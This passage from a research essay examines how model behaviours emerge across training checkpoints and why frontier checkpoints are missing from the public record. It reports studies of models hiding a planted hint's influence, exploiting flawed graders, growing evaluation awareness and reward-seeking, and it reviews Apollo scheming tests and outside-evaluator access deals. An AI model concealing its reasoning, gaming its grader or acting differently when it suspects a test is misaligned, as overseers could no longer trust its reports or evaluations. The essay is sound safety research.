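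A behaviour can increase at one stage and decrease at the next. *Where Does Hint Following and Concealment Arise* (Dhoot) tested Olmo 3 models on 100 multiple-choice questions with a wrong answer planted in the accompanying data. The base model chose the planted answer about one time in ten, and fine-tuning nearly doubled that rate. Among responses that chose the planted answer, the share that hid its influence fell to 43% after fine-tuning and rose above 50% after DPO. Reinforcement learning changed this share very little. Comparing only the base and final models would not have shown the fall and later rise.

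The base model had the highest rate of concealment, which Dhoot treats as an artefact of format. In 85% of these cases it produced very long text, often repeating the question, without discussing the planted answer. In others it gave an answer with no reasoning. The same problem with format affects any comparison across the start of fine-tuning, since a base model may fail a test of reasoning only because it doesn't produce reasoning in the expected form.

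Other weaknesses change very little. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models give less credence to sources with nonsensical methods and, separately, to sources with fabricated statistics. A score of zero means that the model doesn't distinguish good sources from bad. On fabricated statistics, Olmo 3 scored 0.02 after fine-tuning, and Olmo 3.1 scored 0.06 after extended reinforcement learning. On methods, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.61 between the same two points. The paper describes this improvement as steady, although the score dipped to 0.39 after DPO. The extra reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's judgement of methods, since the score rose from 0.53 in Olmo 3 to 0.61 in Olmo 3.1 and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The weakness to fabricated statistics was present after fine-tuning, but the comparison begins there, so it can't show whether fine-tuning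 caused it.

A model's written reasoning can also change while its internal information stays much the same. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied how the 7B Instruct model adds long numbers. A probe could recover the carried digits about as well after fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning. But when Dalton gave one checkpoint's written reasoning to the others, the reinforcement-learning checkpoint's reasoning led to more correct sums than that of the two earlier checkpoints. Probes alone would have shown almost no development between these stages.

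### The same post-training from successive checkpoints

Researchers can also apply the same post-training procedure to checkpoints from several points in pretraining. Differences in the results then show how much the preceding pretraining contributed. This can reveal when a behaviour became easy to bring out, even if none of the checkpoints show it before post-training.

pre-to-post-olmo's *Math-Models* follows this plan for mathematics. The project took 15 pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, annealed each one (lowered its learning rate to finish the run), then fine-tuned it and applied reinforcement learning. Annealing the checkpoints first avoids the handicap that *EvoLM* found in unfinished ones. The release includes the model after each step, so others can test a new behaviour without repeating the training.

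Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied reinforcement learning to pretraining and mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Their training method, GRPO, samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − r̄) / S

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and r̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 give advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

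One condition rewarded correct answers, and the other assigned rewards by coin flip, regardless of correctness. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones at each of the three checkpoints below.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped, with average gains of half a percentage point or less. Near the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning. Correct rewards raised that by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards by 4.3. Five billion tokens into mid-training, the model solved 13.5% before reinforcement learning, and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues call these three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught).

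Testing only the saved checkpoints would have revealed almost no arithmetic ability at any point in pretraining. Unaided scores can also miss differences between checkpoints. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so something relevant had changed between them.

The result for random rewards is less dependable. At the checkpoint where the average gain was 26.8 points, four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, so the other four gained less than four points on average. Across all twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, with gains above 10 points at only three. "Autodidactic" therefore describes an occasional response rather than a lasting state. Some of the study's most striking figures are for the best run in a group. The averages are better evidence, because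 choosing the best run requires knowing the right answers, which random rewards are meant to exclude.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the later checkpoint gained more only because it wrote better answers. They trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards, 16 times for each set. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained an average of 0.6 points and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later checkpoint, the average gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The gain therefore depended on both the quality of the answers and the checkpoint being trained.

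Training with random rewards can improve a model's accuracy in mathematics even when the prompts contain no real problems. Using the model from the end of mid-training, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never rose above 23%. This suggests that the training brought out a way of answering that the model already had, though Mao and colleagues accept that the change could be something as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

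Mid-training usually introduces new data while lowering the learning rate, which makes their effects hard to separate, but the early gain favours the data as the explanation. The stage lasted 50 billion tokens, so if the rate fell in a straight line to zero, it had dropped by only a tenth after the first 5 billion, while the selected text had already changed completely. The timing of gains differs between tasks. At 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions that require looking up invented facts, but to only 8.5% on arithmetic. In Olmo 3 7B, large gains from random rewards came later in mid-training than in OLMo 2.

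More pretraining doesn't always make post-training more effective. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared versions of the first 1-billion-parameter OLMo after instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues attribute this to weights becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so that fine-tuning disturbs more of what the model has learned. So if a behaviour is weaker after post-training from a late checkpoint, the reason may be that fine-tuning did more damage, not that pretraining removed the behaviour. A researcher can check by measuring unrelated abilities before and after fine-tuning, and by repeating the fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

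### When the rewards differ

A commercial developer may reward different things than the open recipe does. According to Lambert, Ai2 relied heavily on answers from other models to train the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. In DPO for the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, on the theory that the model learns from the difference between them. Ettinger and colleagues write that in the reinforcement learning that followed, software checked answers to tasks such as mathematics problems, while another language model scored answers in general chat.

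No stage in this sequence rewards the model when a user enjoys the conversation. If Olmo 3 becomes more flattering during post-training, the cause must be something else, perhaps flattery in the model-written examples or a bias towards it in the model that scored the chat answers. Finding no increase in flattery would not be evidence about whether training on users' ratings makes models more flattering.

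Copied answers also make it harder to tell where a behaviour came from. If talk of being tested appeared within the first 25 steps of the 32B rerun, that would show when Olmo 3 began to imitate it. But reinforcement learning might have first produced the habit in one of the models that wrote the examples, and the Olmo checkpoints can't show whether it did.

The exploits a model learns depend on the flaws in its scoring rule. A model trained against faulty code tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, but it can't learn this if the tests lack the flaw. The absence of cheating in an open run is therefore better evidence about that run's tests than about reinforcement learning in general. The speed at which a behaviour changes across open checkpoints also can't be used to forecast how fast it will change in frontier training. In one developer's run, according to the talk *Eval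 Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint.

RL-Zero omits the fine-tuning examples, but its base model was already trained on instructions and samples of reasoning during mid-training. Lambert reports that Ai2 used trial runs of reinforcement learning to help choose that data. A reasoning habit may therefore appear quickly in an RL-Zero run because mid-training prepared the model for reinforcement learning. Starting the same run from the last checkpoint before mid-training would help separate the effects of mid-training from those of reinforcement learning.

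Because Ai2 published the code and data, a researcher can also change the reward. Two branches could start from the Olmo 3 model after DPO and train on the same questions, one rewarded for correct answers and the other rewarded by a model that imitates users' ratings. If flattery grew only in the second branch, across several seeds, the imitated ratings would be the likely cause. The result would still depend on how closely they matched the ratings a commercial developer collects.

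## Reasoning about frontier runs whose checkpoints are missing

Frontier developers publish almost none of their intermediate checkpoints, so claims about how a frontier model developed its behaviour usually rest on other people's smaller runs. If a behaviour does not appear in those runs, it may also be absent from frontier training, or the open suites may have been unlikely to show it. To judge which is more likely, a researcher needs to know how the gaps in the record arose.

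### Four ways a checkpoint can be missing

A developer may never have saved a checkpoint, may have deleted it, may still hold it privately, or may have published only measurements of it. Outsiders usually can't tell the first three cases apart. When RylanSchaeffer, in *Intermediate Pretraining Checkpoints?*, asked for such files on a model's Hugging Face page, the answer was "We don't have plans for this release," which leaves open whether the files exist.

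| What happened to the checkpoint | Example | What outsiders can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Never saved | The 999 states between two saved OLMo 1 checkpoints | What a rerun would show |
| Saved, then lost or deleted | A few OLMo 7B files, lost through an error | What a rerun or surviving test results would show |
| Kept private | Snapshots of Meta's OPT models | Anything, if the developer grants access |
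| Published only as measurements | Evaluation awareness in an experimental OpenAI run | What the chosen test measured |

Most states of any model are never saved, because each training update overwrites the previous weights. Saving every state would be impractical, but a company that can pay to train a large model can easily afford to store a useful number of them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 175 billion parameters takes up 350 gigabytes, so 154 checkpoints of its weights would need about 54 terabytes.

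Whole runs can be missing too. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), which announces a publicly funded computing cluster, cites internal research estimating that "in some cases" 82% of a training effort goes to exploratory work rather than the final model. The estimate supports Ai2's own argument for sharing such work, and the share may be different for frontier developers. But if it is similar, even a complete set of checkpoints from the final run would leave out most of their training.

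Deletion is hard to document because developers have little reason to announce it. The known losses in open suites were accidents, such as the missing OLMo 7B files and the "checkpointing issue" in Olmo 3.1. For frontier models, the best available evidence is what developers promise to keep. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, so it doesn't cover them unless Anthropic deployed them for significant internal use.

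Anthropic justifies the policy partly by saying that researchers still have much to learn from past models, which would also be a reason to keep their training histories. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published after that model's retirement in January 2026, again mentions only preserving model weights. Anthropic may keep its intermediate checkpoints, but outsiders can't count on their survival. Even the promised weights are safe only while the company lasts, as thezvi also points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*.

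OPT is the best-known case of checkpoints that exist but aren't public. According to the model card in *OPT* (2022), Meta released the models in May 2022 under a non-commercial licence. It restricted access to the largest finished model, giving priority to people with earlier publications, an academic or industry-laboratory email address and a detailed research plan, and its staff screened every request by hand. The training checkpoints are even harder to get. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists them in its survey of public checkpoints as available only to selected researchers on request. Xia and colleagues published findings from these private checkpoints in their comparison of OPT models, but anyone who wants to check those findings has to obtain the same files.

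Frontier developers also keep some intermediate states. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors sample checkpoints from its largest reinforcement-learning run, which it could only do if it had saved them. Developers probably have unpublished measurements too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies specify when evaluations must take place, with "during training" as one example.

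### Why the gaps aren't random

The open suites are far from a fair sample of all training, because developers do not choose at random which checkpoints to release. In their survey, Xu and colleagues count 609 checkpoints for two small GPT-2 models that Stanford trained and 154 for each Pythia model, but only 21 for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. They find none for Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, which all come from large companies.

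Size explains part of this pattern, because a large model's checkpoints take more space to host and more computing power to test. But the smallest Qwen 3 model has only 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than several Pythia models, so file size can't be the reason its checkpoints are missing.

Commercial value is a more likely reason. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why developers guard intermediate states. A competitor with enough of a model's written reasoning could train its own model to imitate it. A short description of the training method can be just as valuable and is harder to protect, because an evaluator who has learned it can't unlearn it. This secrecy can also hide evidence of risk. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites a person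 familiar with past dealings who said that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

A developer could also reasonably publish the finished weights but withhold earlier checkpoints for safety reasons, because a checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse dangerous requests might answer them. But a researcher would need those checkpoints to determine when refusal began.

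Developers also roll runs back to earlier checkpoints during training. Apollo Research gives the example of a model that exploits a flawed grader so heavily that its training suffers. The developer can repair the grader and resume from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. If the developer later published every checkpoint that led to the finished model, the record of that model would be complete, but it would not show that the recipe had once produced the behaviour.

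Researchers also leave some public checkpoints unstudied. Xu and colleagues studied only Pythia and the Stanford GPT-2 models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, partly because a popular analysis library supports them and partly because larger models would have needed too much computing power. A behaviour may therefore be missing from the literature because nobody has tested the public checkpoints that would show it.

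Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Frontier checkpoints fit this description because a behaviour that needs a very large model, a commercially valuable reward or a stage the developer considers dangerous is more likely than others to arise in training whose checkpoints aren't public. Collecting more small open runs won't correct the bias, because they all lack these conditions.

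### How much a failed search should count

Suppose a researcher thinks a behaviour arises in frontier runs with probability p. Let q be the probability that researchers would have found it in the open suites if it does arise in frontier runs. If they looked and didn't find it, the probability becomes

P(arises | not found) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

The numerator is the chance that the behaviour arises but the search missed it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the behaviour doesn't arise. The table gives the result for three starting beliefs.

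| q | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 49% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 43% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 9% | 29% |

If q is 0.05, the failed search should barely change anyone's mind, but if q is 0.9, it should persuade most people who began undecided. A failed search is always some evidence of absence if it could have succeeded, though the evidence may be too weak to matter. So the saying that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule.

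Two things can reduce its value to nothing. If nobody has tested the open checkpoints for the behaviour, q is zero, and "no study has reported it" is no evidence either way. The formula also assumes that open runs never show a behaviour that frontier runs lack, which isn't always true. OPT's smallest model kept assigning more and more probability to fluent nonsense, for example, while the larger ones stopped. If f is the chance of finding the behaviour in open suites when frontier runs don't have it, a failed search multiplies the odds by

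(1 − q) / (1 − f)

When q and f are equal, this is 1 and the search has taught the researcher nothing about frontier runs.

Finding something can be strong evidence even when failing to find it would be weak evidence. For example, a fossil halfway in form between two living species is good evidence that they share an ancestor, because such an animal would be much less likely if they didn't. Failing to find one is only weak evidence against a shared ancestor, because few organisms become fossils and fewer still are found. Similarly, if q is 0.05 and f is 0.005, finding the behaviour in an open suite multiplies the odds by ten, which raises a belief from 50% to 91%, while not finding it lowers the same belief only to 49%.

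### Estimating the chance of detection

Nobody can look q up, but a researcher can break it into parts and estimate each one:

q = size × stage × spacing × test

Each factor is a probability, given that the earlier conditions hold. "Size" is the chance that the behaviour appears in models as small as those in the search, and "stage" is the chance that their training includes whatever produces it. "Spacing" is the chance that at least one tested checkpoint comes from a period when the behaviour is present. The last factor is the chance that the test detects the behaviour in that checkpoint.

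For a lasting ability that models learn from ordinary text and that rarely needs more than a billion parameters, the stage and spacing factors are close to 1. If the size and test factors are each 0.95, q is about 0.9. For a temporary habit that arises when a large model trains on users' ratings, a reasonable guess might be 0.5 for size, 0.2 for stage (open recipes don't use such ratings, but something else might produce the habit), 0.6 for spacing and 0.8 for the test, which gives a q of about 0.05.

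The guesses are rough, and errors in them affect the two examples differently. In the second example, raising size to 0.8 and stage to 0.5 gives a q of 0.19, and a failed search then lowers the probability from 50% to 45%, so the search shows little even if the guesses are far off. The result for the lasting ability is more sensitive to the guesses. If size and test are each 0.8 rather than 0.95, the failed search lowers the probability from 50% to only 26%, not 9%. Anyone who argues from the open record that frontier models lack a behaviour therefore has to defend the estimate of q much more carefully than someone who says the record can't settle the matter.

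The size factor can sometimes come from data. In the memorization study of Pythia, it is the smaller model's recall, which was 0.554 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. An engineer who gave even odds that the 12-billion-parameter model would memorize a passage, then found that the 1.4-billion-parameter model hadn't, should have lowered the estimate to about 31%. The same finding from the 70-million-parameter model, whose recall was 0.197, would have lowered it only to 45%. The compute gap between most open runs and the frontier is far wider than the gap in either comparison.

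The factor is close to zero for some behaviours. One example is the incomplete repair of internal damage, which Gupta and colleagues found only in the three largest Pythia models they tested.

To judge whether a species' absence from a rock is informative, palaeontologists look for other species that lived in the same place and would have fossilized in the same way. If those are common in the rock, the absence is more informative. Researchers can use control behaviours in the same way when a reinforcement-learning habit is absent from open models. They would pick several other habits that developers have documented in frontier models after reinforcement learning, then test the open models for them. If the open models show four out of five, q is probably high for similar habits. If they show none, the absence of the original habit is unremarkable.

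Searching more suites raises q by less than it would if their results were independent. If three suites each had an independent 5% chance of showing a behaviour, the chance that at least one showed it would be 14%. But Pythia, OLMo and Amber share the same main limitation, which is their size. If the behaviour needs a model ten times larger than any of them, none will show it.

### Where the comparison with fossils breaks down

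Taphonomy is a good guide to gaps that form before anyone starts looking, but it deals with natural loss, and most remains that decayed are gone for good. A frontier checkpoint missing from the public record may still be intact on a company's servers, and the company could run new tests on it years later or decide to release it.

That decision belongs to someone with an interest in the result. Rock doesn't preserve fewer fossils of species whose discovery would embarrass it, but a developer can measure a behaviour across its checkpoints and then decide whether to publish. This changes what silence means. Suppose the developer would publish with probability a if its checkpoints showed the behaviour, and with probability b if they didn't. If it publishes nothing, the odds that they show the behaviour are multiplied by

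(1 − a) / (1 − b)

A company's silence about a result can be evidence that the result was troubling, whereas a missing fossil is hardly ever evidence that the animal existed. If the company would announce a clean result 90% of the time and a troubling one 30% of the time, its silence multiplies the odds of a troubling result by seven, which raises a probability of 50% to about 88%.

Silence is this informative only when publication was likely. If a company would publish 10% of clean results and 5% of troubling ones, its silence raises the probability that the results were troubling from 50% to only 51%. The present situation is probably closer to this, because developers publish very little about their intermediate checkpoints, whatever the results. If developers committed to publishing the same tests for every run, a missing result would be much more suspicious than it is now.

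Selective publication also affects favourable results. A developer might test many checkpoints and accurately report only those where the model behaved well. To interpret such a report, a reader needs to know how many checkpoints and behaviours the developer tested, and whether it chose which to report before or after seeing the results.

### Reading the published fragments

A few measurements from inside frontier runs are public. The most useful comes from 2025 work by Apollo Research with OpenAI. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an early and a late checkpoint of one experimental reinforcement-learning run on a model bigger than OpenAI's o3. Awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% at the early checkpoint to 20.6% at the late one.

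Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise, which would be more than four standard errors even if each figure came from only 100 independent answers. The rise is therefore good evidence that this kind of awareness can increase greatly during reinforcement learning on a large model.

Two points can't show exactly when the rise began, though, or whether the rate peaked between them. They also don't isolate a cause, since longer reasoning may explain part of the rise, as it may for the weak or ambiguous remarks in Olmo 3 32B. Scoring both models with the same method would show whether they changed in the same way, but that would require the private checkpoints or their answers.

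The talk also reports that some alignment training of o3 at least doubled its awareness of evaluation. Different kinds of post-training can therefore raise this awareness, and the experimental run alone can't show how much each contributes in a released model.

Another fragment of evidence comes from tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarizes the organization's tests for system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Apollo tested Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints. It found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than those models and checkpoints.

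A comparison like this can't show that the risk is low in absolute terms. If the pre-release checkpoints came from the last days of training, they would probably share any problem that arose earlier, and the comparison would look reassuring even so. The summary gives neither the checkpoints' positions in the run nor separate results for each. The May 2026 entry for Meta's Muse Spark lists a wider set of behaviours, including evaluation awareness, but no earlier checkpoints, so it can't show when any behaviour arose.

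A third result concerns reward-seeking, the tendency of a model to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. Apollo Research summarizes its July 2026 paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* as finding that "production reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking". This summary gives the direction of a change in real frontier training, which open suites can't provide. But without the size of the change, its starting point or the number of runs, the result is hard to compare with anything in the open record.

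Evaluation awareness can distort all such comparisons. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. If a late checkpoint misbehaves less often than an early one, the model may have become better behaved or better at recognizing tests. A fragment that reports misbehaviour should therefore also report evaluation awareness at the same checkpoints.

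Developers could make these fragments much more useful without releasing any weights. For each checkpoint, they could state how far through the run it came, how many answers it gave and which test was used to score them. They could also explain why they chose that pair and say how many other behaviours they measured. Giving each checkpoint's position as a percentage of the run, such as 20% or 90%, would reveal little about the run's length or cost.

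### Whether embedded evaluators will see the checkpoints

In September 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Some of these evaluators will now see intermediate states. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as listing "model checkpoints" among the materials it will provide, but the terms differ between the four organizations.

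thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the main provisions. Apollo Research will receive selected training checkpoints, related training data and records of OpenAI's interventions during training. METR will sample checkpoints and model outputs from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce, a research laboratory that will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, receives selected models, with no mention of checkpoints. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will help monitor training runs.

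Anthropic's arrangement is broader in some ways but less explicit on this point. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports Anthropic's statement that embedded evaluators could observe training. That probably includes at least some intermediate checkpoints, but neither report says that METR can test them.

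| Assessor and developer | Access to intermediate states | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected training checkpoints | Four months; OpenAI may withhold material |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampled checkpoints from one run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | None mentioned | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Probable, through monitoring of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
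| METR at Anthropic | Probable, not confirmed | Model architecture off limits |

Access to selected checkpoints is useful, but it matters who selects them. OpenAI chose the run that METR will examine, though METR is to set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. If an assessor finds nothing in the checkpoints it received, the value of that result again depends on q, which is lower if the developer could leave out the most revealing part of the run.

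The evaluators also have limited ways to find out what they are missing. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the four has access to OpenAI's internal messaging system. The report also says that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Access to staff matters because they may know about an abandoned branch that appears in none of the files.

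The public will see reports but not the checkpoints. Apollo Research has agreed to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo Research can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. At Anthropic, METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. These rules make omissions easier to interpret, since readers would at least know that something was missing.

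One of Apollo Research's proposals would be especially valuable for dating a behaviour. The evaluator and developer would find two checkpoints that were close together in a run but behaved very differently, and the developer would share only the training data used between them. This would give an onset interval for a frontier run, along with the data needed to investigate the cause. The pilot could use an old run, whose secrets have lost much of their commercial value. Apollo Research hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption, but the method would work with any competent assessor.

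It also suggests an easier first step, in which the evaluator writes a fixed set of tests and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the results. The evaluator would never handle the weights, but it couldn't follow up a surprising result with new tests, and it would have to trust that the developer had tested the right checkpoints.

A developer could reduce the need for trust by saving a regular series of checkpoints, including those from abandoned branches, and publishing each file's hash and position in the run when it is saved. Publishing the hashes would not expose the weights. If an evaluator gained access years later, it could check the files against the hashes and count how many were missing.
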